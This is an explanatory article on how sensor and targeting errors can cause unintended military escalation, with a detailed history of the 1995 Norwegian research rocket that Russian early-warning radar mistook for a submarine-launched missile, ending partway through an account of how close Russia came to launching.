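# Unintended escalation from autonomous weapons, and the Norwegian rocket incident of 1995

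## How a sensor's error can lead to war

Unintended escalation occurs when a conflict widens or intensifies though no government meant it to. Machines have contributed to it since the early missile age, when governments began to rely on automatic sensors to detect attacks. Weapons that select and attack targets without an operator have since become another possible cause. Either kind of machine can misidentify what it detects, and a government may then use force it never planned to use against someone who was not attacking. The Norwegian rocket incident of 1995, in which a rocket from Norway apparently resembled a submarine-launched missile on Russian radar, is among the best-known examples of such an error. Most of these errors do not lead to war, because that takes several failures in a row.

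### Weapons that choose targets and software that advises

An autonomous weapon system is one that, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human input. This definition is close to the one in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reproduces. The Pentagon counts a weapon as autonomous if it can fire without waiting for an operator, even if an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

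Diplomats have not yet agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a working draft by a United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, refers to weapons and components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. That wording remains provisional, because in November 2026 governments gave themselves two more years to develop an international instrument, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026). *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026) treats target selection as the main test of autonomy. By that test, a drone that finds its own target vehicle is autonomous, but one that loses its radio link and keeps chasing the vehicle its operator picked is not.

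With a human *in the loop*, a person must approve each engagement. With a human *on the loop*, the machine acts unless a person stops it. If the person does nothing, whether from doubt, distraction or lack of time, only the second kind of weapon fires. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* matches the first arrangement roughly to semi-autonomous weapons and the second to supervised autonomous weapons, but its example of Anduril's Altius drone shows how loosely the labels are used. The company has marketed the drone as having an operator on the loop, while its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final call on each target. The same drone can therefore belong to either category, depending on how its owner chooses to operate it.

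American policy does not require a person in the loop. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treats that requirement as a myth, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) confirms that the United States does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

A decision-support system is software that analyses data or recommends an action. It does not fire weapons, and a person decides whether to act on its output. In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer divide these systems into those that describe a situation, those that predict what will happen next, and those that prescribe a course of action. They argue that even a system that only describes can do harm, because the layout of a screen or the wording of a summary may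 push an officer towards an escalatory conclusion. They also warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Understanding how the software works does not always prevent this, since the user may still lack the time to check the output.

### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

SIPRI classifies escalation by the state's intent. Escalation is deliberate when a state intends it. It is inadvertent when a state acts on purpose without expecting to escalate the conflict, usually by crossing a line that its rival considers critical. It is accidental when it results from a mistaken or unauthorised act.

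*False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a paper by Barrett for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, gives a hypothetical example of inadvertent escalation. An air force bombs command posts during an ordinary campaign. The defenders think the bombing is meant to take away their nuclear option and turn to nuclear weapons, which the planners of the raid had not expected. In accidental escalation, the leaders know where the threshold for escalation is, but some of their forces cross it anyway, because a crew bombs the wrong target or strays over a border, or because somebody wrote bad rules of engagement.

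A missile launch in response to a false alarm is hard to classify under this scheme. The leader who orders it intends to use nuclear weapons, but wrongly believes the country is under attack. Barrett calls the result inadvertent nuclear war. Under SIPRI's definitions, "accidental" fits better because the launch is based on a mistake, and the same label applies when a weapon shoots down the wrong aircraft. The broader term "unintended escalation" avoids this disagreement, and is also safer for cases where one side responds deliberately to the other's accident.

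### The five links

A sensor's error can lead to war through five steps: detection, classification, the decision to act, the other side's interpretation of that act, and the other side's response. A person may be able to stop the process at any step.

An air-defence radar on a tense frontier can register an object that is not there, or a fault between the radar and the operator's screen can display a track that no radar produced. The operator can stop either error by checking the equipment and asking whether any other sensor has detected the same object. Advance notice of a flight or rocket launch from a neighbouring country also helps, if it reaches the operator.

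A classification error occurs when a system detects a real object but mislabels it, for example by displaying an airliner as a bomber. Human operators contribute context at this stage. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes American missile-warning systems as semi-automated, with machines detecting and tracking possible launches and human operators interpreting them. Judging whether a launch is a threat, unlike detecting it, takes some understanding of the political and military situation. An analyst can ask, for instance, why an enemy would start a war with a single missile. SIPRI's paper makes a related point that predictive software may be very good at predicting where a missile will land, which is a matter of physics, but bad at predicting an adversary's intentions. There is also little data for training such software. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) observe in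 *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that there have been few real nuclear crises.

When the decision to act is made, a person in the loop can withhold approval, and a person on the loop can intervene if there is time. Where a weapon has neither, the last human decision is to switch it on in a certain place and for a certain period. An autonomous weapon therefore combines the first three links in a single device, possibly within seconds. The decision to use nuclear weapons is made at a much higher level. According to a SIPRI paper, in France, Russia and the United States one leader can order their use, while China may require the consent of a collective body. The paper recommends several layers of human authorisation to protect against both technical faults and biased judgement.

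The fourth link is how the other side interprets the shot and responds. A government that has lost an aircraft has the wreckage and perhaps a recording, but not the radar picture that led to the shot. It must work out whether the shot was ordered or resulted from a blunder or a malfunction, and the government that fired may need time to find that out too. A quick admission over a hotline can break the chain here. Otherwise, the injured state can demand an inquiry and compensation, or it can shoot back. If it shoots back, the first state's sensors detect a real attack, and the sequence starts again without a sensor error.

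A nuclear false alarm leaves fewer chances to stop the escalation. Once a state has launched missiles on a false warning, the other side's sensors will register a real attack, and its officers will correctly report one. Intercontinental missiles also could not be recalled after launch, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University that publishes declassified documents. All the protection therefore has to come from the first three links.

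Barrett lays out those early links as a fault tree, a diagram that works back from an outcome to the combinations of events that could cause it. A false alarm leads to a launch only if it is serious enough to reach a middle level of concern, officers then raise it to a high level, and leaders choose to fire. In quiet times, operators have time to identify minor alarms as false, so those alarms go no further. In a crisis, a minor alarm is treated as serious if operators cannot resolve it before leaders have to decide, so the number of dangerous alarms rises even though the sensors are no worse.

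### Early warning and the time it leaves

Russia and the United States both watch for missiles with satellites and radar. The satellites detect the hot gases of a rocket's plume, and the radars detect the missile itself as it flies through space. Operators look for an event that shows up on both, a check called dual phenomenology, because whatever causes a false alarm on one is unlikely to cause one on the other. A fire at an oil facility or sunlight on high cloud might look like a plume to a satellite, but neither shows up on radar as an incoming missile.

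Barrett identifies two ways a false warning can occur even when satellite and radar are used to check each other. A fault in the computers or communications behind the sensors can generate an alarm that came from neither of them. Or the rocket can be real but harmless, or at least not nuclear, so the warning may be false even though both sensors correctly detected a launch.

A land-based missile takes just under thirty minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group in Washington, uses that figure to calculate how much time an American president could have. The American launch process takes about two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for missiles on submarines, which leaves at most twenty-eight and eighteen minutes respectively. In that time, crews must detect the attack and characterise it correctly, commanders must report it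 and set out the options, and the president must choose. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), on the command of nuclear forces, cites estimates that the president would have less than ten minutes to choose.

Missiles from a submarine near the coast have a much shorter distance to travel. If their flight takes roughly ten to fifteen minutes, and launching land-based missiles in reply takes two, about eight to thirteen minutes remain to detect the attack, report it and decide on a response. Countries that are close together can have even less time. Su and colleagues contrast the closeness of India and Pakistan with the distances between the United States and China or Russia, which tend to allow more reaction time.

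How much these minutes matter depends on when a government plans to retaliate. A government that follows *launch on warning* fires its missiles on early-warning data alone, before any warhead has exploded. One that follows *retaliation after ride-out* absorbs the attack first, then retaliates with its surviving forces.

The case for launch on warning is that missiles in fixed silos may not survive an attack. A country that waits may therefore have fewer missiles to retaliate with, and an enemy who knows this may be tempted to strike first. The National Security Archive's *Launch on Warning Nuclear Strategy and Its Insider Critics* (2019) includes a 1968 history from the Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber and missile force. The history calls launching on warning "the best military answer" to a possible strike on the silos by Soviet submarine missiles. The option was feasible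 by then because the solid-fuelled Minuteman could launch in seconds, while early liquid-fuelled missiles had needed up to fifteen minutes. It entered the official war plan under Presidents Carter and Reagan.

The argument against launching on warning is that a leader who does so on a false alarm starts a nuclear war. A leader who waits learns half an hour later that nothing has exploded. To wait, however, a state needs weapons, communications and leaders that can survive a real attack, and it needs to trust that they will. Congress was worried enough about haste to commission a study of ways to give the president more time, *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, by Chambers, Warden and colleagues.

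American officials tend to prefer the phrase "launch under attack", meaning a launch after several independent sensors have confirmed the warning. Su and colleagues find the phrase misleading because the country would still launch its missiles before the first enemy warhead exploded. The phrase does imply a higher standard of evidence, so Barrett expects fewer false indications of attack under this approach. SIPRI places Russia and the United States among the states with a launch-on-warning posture and France among those without one. China and India have pledged not to use nuclear weapons first and typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. However, according to Su and colleagues, the United States has claimed that China may be moving towards launch on warning, and some analysts argue that India is building up the capability.

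### What an alarm is worth

How much an officer should trust an alarm depends on the quality of the sensor and on how likely an attack was before the alarm went off. The figures below are illustrative, since nobody knows the true ones.

When attacks are rare, even an accurate warning system gives mostly false alarms. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 1,000,000, and the system detects 99.9% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of quiet days. Over a million days, or about 2,700 years, there would be one attack on average, and the system would almost certainly detect it. It would also give a false alarm on about 1,000 of the 999,999 quiet days, so only about 1 in 1,000 alarms would be real.

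The same calculation is easier to extend in the form of odds, using what statisticians know as Bayes' rule:

*odds of attack after the alarm = odds before × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate)*

For this sensor, the term in brackets is 0.999 ÷ 0.001, or 999. An alarm therefore multiplies the odds of an attack by about a thousand, raising them from one in a million to about one in a thousand. If a second, fully independent sensor of the same quality also raises the alarm, the odds rise by another factor of about a thousand and become nearly even, which means the chance of an attack is about 50%.

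This result holds only if the sensors' errors are independent. If both sensors fail from the same cause, such as a fault in the computer that handles their data, the second will give a false alarm whenever the first does. Its alarm then adds no information, and the chance of an attack stays at 1 in 1,000. Even if only a tenth of the first sensor's false alarms come from a cause that also sets off the second, a double alarm means an attack about 1 time in 100, compared with 1 in 2 for independent sensors.

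| Situation | Chance of attack before the alarm | Chance of attack after it |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet day, one sensor | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Quiet day, two sensors that always fail together | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Quiet day, two sensors, a tenth of false alarms shared | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 100 |
| Quiet day, two independent sensors | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 2 |
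| Crisis, one sensor | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 |
| Crisis, two independent sensors | 1 in 1,000 | 999 in 1,000 |

A crisis makes an attack more likely before any alarm sounds. If relations are so bad that the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 1,000, a single alarm from one sensor raises it to one half. The same fault in the same equipment can then set off an alarm that officers would have been right to dismiss a month earlier but would now be right to report to the head of state.

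The decision, though, depends on how likely the leader thinks an attack is. Barrett notes that a crisis can be one-sided, with one government convinced that war may be close and the other unaware that anything is wrong. Suppose the true chance of an attack is still 1 in 1,000,000, but a frightened leadership puts it at 1 in 1,000. After one alarm, it will conclude that there is about an even chance that an attack has begun, when such an alarm is false 999 times out of 1,000.

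### False alarms against missed attacks

An obvious remedy for false alarms is to raise the detector's threshold, the signal strength at which it sounds the alarm, but the system then misses more real attacks. Suppose, again for illustration, that a higher threshold cuts false alarms from one quiet day in 1,000 to one in 100,000 but makes the system miss one attack in ten. About 1 alarm in 12 would then be real, instead of 1 in 1,000. If engineers instead lowered the threshold so that the system missed only one attack in 10,000 but gave a false alarm on one quiet day in 100, about 1 alarm in 10,000 would be real.

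Combining sensors does not eliminate the problem. Suppose a system uses two independent sensors, each as accurate as the original. If it raises an alarm only when both detect an attack, it gives a false alarm on about one day in a million but misses about one attack in 500. If either sensor can trigger the alarm, the system misses about one attack in a million but gives a false alarm on about one day in 500.

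Only a better way of telling missiles from other objects can reduce both false alarms and missed attacks at once, and some people think artificial intelligence could help. Agahi describes software that Northrop Grumman, an American arms manufacturer, was developing in 2024 to filter out false missile tracks by an object's speed, shape and altitude. If such a tool removed nine in ten false alarms and missed no real attacks, an alarm on a quiet day would indicate a real attack about 1 time in 100. That would be a large improvement, but the alarm would still be a very poor reason to launch.

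Where a state sets the threshold depends on which mistake it fears more, and that depends heavily on its launch plan. A government that plans to ride out an attack can tolerate a late or missed warning, so it can demand strong evidence. Under launch on warning, a state that misses an attack may lose its missiles, so it has reason to accept weaker evidence. Su and colleagues report that the fear of missing a fast or stealthy strike, along with the risk of false alarms, may lead states to automate more, and sooner. The pressure is likely to be greatest on states with small arsenals. SIPRI expects large and varied nuclear forces to stay relatively secure as the technology for finding them improves, while smaller forces may become more vulnerable.

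## The rocket launched from Norway on 25 January 1995

The Russian radar that set off the Norwegian rocket incident was working properly. It detected a real rocket, which American and Norwegian scientists had launched from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. The rocket's track was then mistaken for that of a missile from an American submarine. Norway had written to Russia about the launch five weeks earlier, but the radar crew apparently never learned of the letter. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* counts the incident among four occasions when warning systems either malfunctioned or misinterpreted harmless events.

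### A launch that waited for the aurora

The scientists wanted to find out what drives a fountain of plasma (electrically charged gas) that shoots thousands of kilometres into space from the upper atmosphere on the Earth's day side. Cornell University led the project, working with NASA, the Norwegian Space Centre and several American and Norwegian universities. According to NASA's *Sounding of the Cleft Ion Fountain Energization Region (SCIFER)*, the rocket reached the fountain itself only near the top of its flight, at almost 1,500 kilometres. Most accounts put the peak at about 1,450 kilometres.

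The team used a Black Brant XII to get that high. A sounding rocket like this one carries instruments up on an arc and lets them fall back without going into orbit. The Independent described it as a 21-metre, four-stage rocket from the Canadian company Bristol Aerospace. Chatham House, a London research institute, cites leaked information that the first stage came from a retired American tactical missile and gave the rocket much more boost than its Norwegian predecessors had.

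According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Close Calls* (2018), Andøya had launched 607 research rockets since 1962, none as big as the Black Brant. It also says the Black Brant was roughly the same size as a Trident II, the American submarine-launched missile. The two are similar in length at most, since a Trident II is far wider and heavier.

The scientists could not fix the launch date in advance because it depended on conditions that Deehr lists in *SCIFER-Ground-Based Observations*. The magnetic field carried by the solar wind had to stay within set limits for more than twenty minutes, green auroral arcs had to appear against a red background, and instruments on the ground had to register magnetic pulsations. The lead scientist followed all this from Longyearbyen, on the Svalbard archipelago, over which the rocket would fly. The plan was to hold the countdown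 at two and a half minutes until the conditions were right, so even the scientists would know the launch time only minutes beforehand.

### The letter of 21 December

On 21 December 1994, the Norwegian Foreign Ministry sent the heads of the foreign embassies in Oslo a note announcing the launch of three rockets, a four-stage Black Brant XII and two small meteorological rockets. They could go up between 5 a.m. and noon on any of the 27 days from 15 January to 10 February, depending on scientific criteria. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, published the text of the note on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2005).

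The ministry then told seagoing traffic where each stage should come down. The distances below follow from the coordinates in the note.

| Stage of the Black Brant XII | Predicted place of impact | Distance from the launcher |
|---|---|---|
| First | Beside the launch site | up to 1.3 km |
| Second | 69°25′ N | about 14 km |
| Third | 73°27′ N | about 460 km |
| Fourth | 85°38′ N | about 1,800 km |

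An officer who plotted the last of these points would have seen that the rocket would fly very far, almost due north. But the ministry did not give the rocket's size or altitude, or mention that Andøya had never launched anything as powerful. It asked the ambassadors to help pass the information to their national authorities and added that no reply was necessary. Without a reply, Norway could not tell whether the message had reached any radar operators.

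Norway sent an ordinary diplomatic note because it had no special channel to Russia for such warnings. A 1988 agreement required the Soviet Union and the United States to notify each other of ballistic missile launches, but as Chatham House explains, it did not cover scientific flights. To reach the crew on duty at a radar station, the note had to pass from the Russian embassy in Oslo to the Foreign Ministry in Moscow, and then through the armed forces.

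The note got at least as far as the embassy. In Moscow 2x2 Television's *TV Interview with Norwegian Official on Rocket Launch* (1995), broadcast the day after the launch, the Norwegian embassy's press aide said that Russian officials had just confirmed this to his ambassador. He too gave the date as 21 December. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that Norway notified other governments on 14 December, but the date on the note itself is better evidence.

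Accounts differ on what happened to the note next. Chatham House quotes one claim that an error at the Russian Foreign Ministry kept it from the General Staff and every other part of the military, and another, from the American senator Pat Roberts, that it "got lost in the mail". The embassy's receipt counts against Roberts's version, at least for the first leg of the journey. *War Scare*, a 1999 book by the former CIA official Peter Pry, attributes a third explanation to an unnamed Russian general, who reportedly said that Foreign Ministry officials took the warning to seafarers literally and informed only the sailors. The note's wording makes this plausible, but the story relies on one anonymous source, and the note's closing request was to inform national authorities in general.

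Podvig suggests that somebody may instead have registered the letter, but that nobody noticed how big the rocket would be. After more than 600 launches from Andøya, officers may have expected another rocket of the usual size and been unprepared for what appeared on the radar. If he is right, passing the letter on would not have been enough, because somebody also had to read the coordinates and work out what they implied.

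In January 1999 Norway launched another research rocket and again told Russia beforehand. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, reported that a Russian spokesman announced matter-of-factly the same day that the sensors had detected the rocket and confirmed that it posed no threat. This gives some idea of what a working notification could do, although the crews also had the memory of 1995 to help them.

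### Twenty-four minutes

The rocket left Andøya at 06:24:48 Universal Time on 25 January, which was 07:24 in Norway and 09:24 in Moscow. The launch came on the eleventh day of the period given in the letter, well inside the permitted hours. On Deehr's schedule, the rocket would reach its highest point about twelve minutes after launch. The descent would take about as long, which agrees with the 24 minutes usually given for the whole flight. The ground stations lost the signal 19 minutes and 45 seconds after launch.

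Many accounts say the rocket fell near Spitsbergen, the largest island of Svalbard, and The Independent reported that the last part came down in the sea off the island. According to NASA, however, the payload flew over the middle of Svalbard and came down on the polar ice cap. "Near Spitsbergen" is imprecise and possibly wrong, because the impact point in the Norwegian letter is about 600 kilometres north of the island, though the ministry allowed for an error of about the same distance.

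The Norwegians considered the flight a complete success. "Until the phone started ringing we were all very happy," one of the officials responsible told The Independent. He had worked in the business since 1964 and had never seen anything like what followed.

The calls came because of a news report that Russia had shot down a missile. The Moscow Times' *False Report of Missile Attack Sets Off Alarm* describes how the report briefly moved the currency markets while Russian officials said they knew nothing about a shoot-down. The report shocked the Norwegian authorities, according to the Oslo Nuclear Project's *Simulation package*, a University of Oslo teaching exercise that draws on Norwegian archives. Even after the report had been discredited, unnamed sources in the Russian Defence Ministry told the Interfax news agency that it was too early to say whether the launch had been a test of Russia's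 warning radars. Chief of the General Staff Mikhail Kolesnikov told Interfax that the rocket could be described as a new type of operational-tactical missile.

The Los Angeles Times reported the launch, and the false claim that the rocket had been shot down, on 26 January. On 27 January the Financial Times and the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported President Yeltsin's remark that he had used his nuclear briefcase, the portable terminal that links a Russian leader to his commanders. Some later accounts wrongly claim that the public heard about the incident only a week afterwards.

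### What the radar detected

Russia has never officially disclosed what followed the detection, as Podvig notes in PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*. Public accounts of the radar crew come from interviews, recollections and unnamed officers, and some of them conflict.

Most accounts place the detection at Olenegorsk, an early-warning station on the Kola Peninsula in the Russian Arctic. In 2014 the Russian military newspaper Krasnaya Zvezda covered the incident as part of the history of a different radar, at Pechora, farther east. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020), which collects Russian and Western accounts, includes an extract from that article. Both stations may have tracked the rocket.

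Olenegorsk is about 700 kilometres from Andøya. The curve of the Earth hides the launch pad and the first few tens of kilometres of the climb, so the crew would not have seen the launch itself. They saw an object already climbing fast and had to work out its starting point from its path. Andøya lies on the edge of the Norwegian Sea, where an American submarine might have been.

Like a Trident, the rocket had several stages and shed them as it rose. Common Dreams' *How a Nuclear Near-Miss in '95 Would Be a Disaster Today* (2015) says that one stage stopped burning at about the height and speed expected of a Trident. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995* notes that the rocket also dropped its nosecone at a similar height and speed. Pry says that after the stages separated, the radar picture looked like several warheads from one missile,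 but that detail appears to come from his book alone.

It is unclear whether a machine or a person made the error. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, a computer compared the radar data with its stored patterns and identified the rocket as a Trident missile. Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian diplomat, wrote in 1997 that computers had classified it as a combat missile and flashed a warning. Chatham House blames the human operators, saying they misjudged the rocket because they did not have Norway's information.

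These versions are compatible if the computer proposed a label that the officers had no information to challenge, but they imply different remedies. Better software might have helped prevent a bad match, whereas the officers needed the letter to challenge one. Even very good software would have had difficulty if General Anatoly Sokolov, of the Russian missile-warning force, was right that a civilian rocket and a nuclear missile look practically the same early in flight.

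The museum's account, which draws heavily on Pry, quotes Sokolov. He recalled that the duty officer reported a ballistic missile from Norwegian territory. This fits poorly with a submarine launch, unless the crew were unsure of the launch point or thought a submarine was close to the coast. Sokolov added that on the best trajectory for range the rocket could have flown 3,500 kilometres, which he gave as the distance to Moscow. Moscow is only about 1,850 kilometres from Andøya, so by his estimate of the range the capital was well within reach.

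By Bayes' rule, if a Trident and a research rocket are equally likely to produce the observed track, the track doesn't change the odds between them, and the officer has to rely on what he already knows. Hundreds of research rockets had gone up from Andøya, and no submarine had ever attacked Russia, but none of those rockets had flown like this one. If the officer had had a note listing the launch site, the hours and the northward impact points, he could probably have identified it as a research rocket.

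### One explosion before the main attack

A lone missile would normally be evidence against an attack, but Russian planners had a scenario in which an attack would begin with one. An American submarine would fire a missile whose warhead would explode high above the atmosphere to blind the early-warning radars. The main attack would follow while the radars were blinded.

Such an explosion disrupts radar in two ways. Its gamma rays produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of radio energy that can disable electronics and communications over a wide area. It also leaves regions of electrically charged air that absorb and bend radar beams. Common Dreams describes a plan in which other submarines in the North Atlantic have already fired many more missiles, which are still below the radar horizon when the first warhead explodes. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' version, the radar disruption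 hides missiles launched from silos in the United States. Both plans aim to destroy Russia's land-based missiles before they can be launched.

According to a 2018 article in the Russian newspaper Nezavisimaya Gazeta, the Russian military was studying such an attack at the time of the Norwegian launch, so the crew may have had a ready explanation for a lone rocket. Chatham House also mentions the fear of an attack on the Kola Peninsula, the base of many Russian nuclear submarines. An American submarine had collided with a Russian one in the Arctic Ocean in 1993, and the institute suggests that this may have made the operators quicker to see a threat, though no operator is on record as saying so.

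Chatham House reports that two Russian early-warning satellites, Cosmos-2217 and Cosmos-2261, were working correctly and watching the American missile fields. They would have detected a launch from the silos but not one from the sea. Common Dreams argues that Russia had no other way to check for Tridents already on their way from the Atlantic or the Pacific, which left the radar crew without a second kind of sensor to consult about a submarine launch. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, describe Russia's whole network of warning radars and satellites as breaking down in those years.

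### The corridor from North Dakota to Moscow

In popular accounts, the rocket flew into the corridor that American missiles would take from North Dakota to Moscow. Common Dreams writes that it flew "into the middle of the major attack corridor" from the missile fields at Grand Forks.

The claim is only partly right. The shortest route from Grand Forks to Moscow passes about 100 kilometres south-west of Andøya, so the launch site was close to it. But the rocket flew north, away from that route. It was nearly 800 kilometres from the route at its highest point, and its predicted impact point was about 1,400 kilometres from it.

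In a wider sense of "corridor", the rocket did enter a part of the sky that an American attack might use, because missiles from the same fields to targets in the Urals or Siberia would fly much closer to the North Pole than missiles aimed at Moscow. The Union of Concerned Scientists makes the more careful claim that the rocket's path looked like one that could carry a warhead to a good position for blinding the radars. This explains the alarm better, because it does not require the rocket to have followed the line to Moscow.

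### Why the direction took minutes to establish

The rocket flew north, but it could pass for a threat to Russia, in the east, because nobody can calculate where a rocket will land while its engine is burning and its speed and direction keep changing. The Black Brant had four engines that burned in succession. A radar could project its landing point only after the last engine stopped and gravity alone determined its path.

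The rocket's steep climb made its landing point harder to predict. It was rising several times faster than it was moving north, and early in such a track the horizontal motion is small and difficult to measure. An error of 100 metres per second moves the predicted landing point by more than 140 kilometres over a 24-minute flight. The estimate improves as the radar tracks the rocket for longer.

In the blinding scenario, the warhead only has to reach a suitable point in space, not come down on Russia. It could reach that point on the way up or near the top of its path, within about twelve minutes of launch. The officers therefore needed to know where the rocket would be at every moment until then, as well as where it would fall.

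Accounts differ on how long the Russians needed to assess the rocket. An unnamed officer told the newspaper Izvestia in 1997 that its path pointed towards Spitsbergen and called for nothing extraordinary, and the paper reported that the crew resolved the matter quickly. Pry is the source of the often-repeated claim that tracking took eight of the ten minutes available for a decision. According to Common Dreams, the military tracked the rocket until it had passed its peak. These accounts could all be true, since the crew may have been satisfied well before its superiors were.

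The crew's instructions did not allow them to wait until they were sure before reporting the alarm. Nikolay Devyanin, a Russian specialist on the warning system quoted by the museum from Pry's book, said there was no time to ask superiors for advice. He also thought the officers were afraid of being blamed. In 1987 Mathias Rust, a German teenager, had flown a light aircraft past the Soviet air defences and landed beside Red Square, and nobody wanted to be responsible for another embarrassment like that. The crew reported a possible missile to Moscow, as they had practised dozens of times in drills.

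## How close the 1995 alarm came to a nuclear launch

After the radar crew's report on 25 January 1995, Russia could launch a missile only if officers in Moscow believed the alarm, the country's leaders unlocked the forces, and somebody then gave the order. Writers disagree about how close the world came to nuclear war. They largely agree about the rocket, but differ on how far up the chain of command the alarm went and whether Russian leaders would have fired before anything had exploded.

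### From an alarm to a launch order

Russia inherited its launch procedure from the Soviet Union, which began to develop it in the late 1960s. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reconstructs the steps. Two of his main sources are Valery Yarynich, a colonel who helped to design the Soviet command system, and Gennady Khromov, who worked with the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission from the 1960s. In peacetime, the forces physically cannot carry out a launch order. If an attack seems to be under way, the procedure is roughly as follows:

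1. The early-warning system raises an alarm and grades it, for example as "a single target", "a group of targets" or "a massive launch".
2. Officers at the command centre of the early-warning army, and perhaps also at that of the air defence forces, evaluate the alarm and pass it to the General Staff. The gravest alarms may go up automatically, with the evaluation following.
3. The duty officer at the General Staff validates the alarm and sets up a conference call over Kavkaz, a dedicated secure network. The call probably has to include the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
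4. If they agree to act, they use their nuclear briefcases, known as Chegets, to transmit the preliminary command. It makes a later launch order physically transmissible, but it launches nothing.
5. The General Staff waits for proof of the attack, normally nuclear explosions on the country's own territory.
6. The leaders decide whether to give the launch order. They can also decide not to respond.

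Podvig thinks the threshold for issuing the preliminary command is not especially high, because the command commits nobody to a launch. The threshold for the launch order is much higher. Khromov told him that Soviet leaders might not have retaliated even for a single nuclear explosion, which they could have taken for an accident.

Nobody outside the system knows exactly whose agreement a Russian nuclear launch requires. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia’s NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, writes that only the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff have briefcases, and that the missile forces need a code from at least two of the three. Podvig thinks a Soviet leader almost certainly could not act alone. Both accounts fit poorly with SIPRI's view that a single leader can order nuclear use in Russia, although a president may well be able to get the agreement of two men he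 appointed.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* describes a system in which the General Staff holds the launch codes and can start an attack without the politicians' permission. If that is right, the briefcases are a weaker safeguard than they appear. Podvig, however, insists that the preliminary command cannot be given without the national leadership.

The rule about waiting for explosions came out of a dispute over missile programmes in the late 1960s, which insiders called the "small civil war". A government commission considered launch on warning and rejected it in favour of retaliating after absorbing an attack. American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most of the Soviet silos, and Soviet radars, based on Soviet soil, would detect incoming missiles too late to give leaders much time. Satellites could confirm an attack but, according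 to Podvig, could not give leaders more time to decide.

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union added the option of retaliating during an attack, though still after the first explosions. Engineers hardened the missiles so that they could take off while warheads were hitting neighbouring silos. One of them, the R-36M2, has a black coating that apparently helped it fly through a mushroom cloud.

The usual English name for this option is "launch from under attack", which is easy to confuse with the American "launch under attack", meaning a launch before any warhead has exploded. Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019), Podvig's website, adds that writers often translate the Russian term as "launch on warning", which is wrong by Khromov's definitions. Some of the disagreement about 1995 may therefore come from translation.

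### Perimeter

Waiting for explosions before launching risks losing the people who are supposed to give the order. The Soviet Union built Perimeter to solve this problem. Its rockets carry radio transmitters and, in flight, broadcast the launch order directly to the surviving missiles, so no headquarters in between has to be working. Ryabikhin, citing the Russian Defence Ministry's website, dates Perimeter's introduction to 1986.

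A crew in a hardened reserve command post controls these rockets. Yarynich's 2003 book, as quoted by a former colleague in a comment beneath Ryabikhin's paper, gives three conditions for the crew to act. The leaders must already have sent the preliminary authorisation, the crew must have lost all communication with them, and several types of sensor, such as visual and seismic, must have detected nuclear explosions. If no evidence of explosions arrives within a certain time, the system returns to its initial state.

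Yarynich wrote that Perimeter could not prepare a launch order without its crew, although Western journalists often call it the "Dead Hand" and describe it as a machine that would retaliate on its own. He told his colleague that he had argued against full automation. According to Podvig, documents from the 1980s show that Soviet officials discussed an automatic mode. They would have switched it on in a period of threat and told the adversary about it, presumably to discourage a strike on the leadership. The idea did not win enough support, and the system never operated that way.

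How much discretion the crew has remains unknown. The commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, but officials have not explained how the current version works. Ryabikhin mentions unconfirmed claims that it is built around artificial intelligence software.

Perimeter could not by itself have started a war over the Norwegian rocket. As Yarynich describes it, the crew would have needed both a loss of communications and real nuclear explosions before launching, and neither occurred.

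### The argument that Russia nearly fired

The journalist David Hoffman told the alarming version in The Washington Post in March 1998. Roberts (1998) had the article printed in the Congressional Record as part of *NATO Expansion*, a speech to the US Senate. Much of Hoffman's account comes from Nikolai Devyanin, identified in the article as the chief designer of the nuclear briefcase. In this account, radar operators reported an unidentified missile with an unknown destination, and a general on duty received the report on a terminal called Krokus. Like the operators, he preferred to pass the report on rather than take the blame for a disaster. He sent it into the Kavkaz network, which activated all three briefcases. Yeltsin spoke to the two other holders by telephone while they followed the rocket on their terminals. By then, Devyanin said, the command system was "operating in combat mode".

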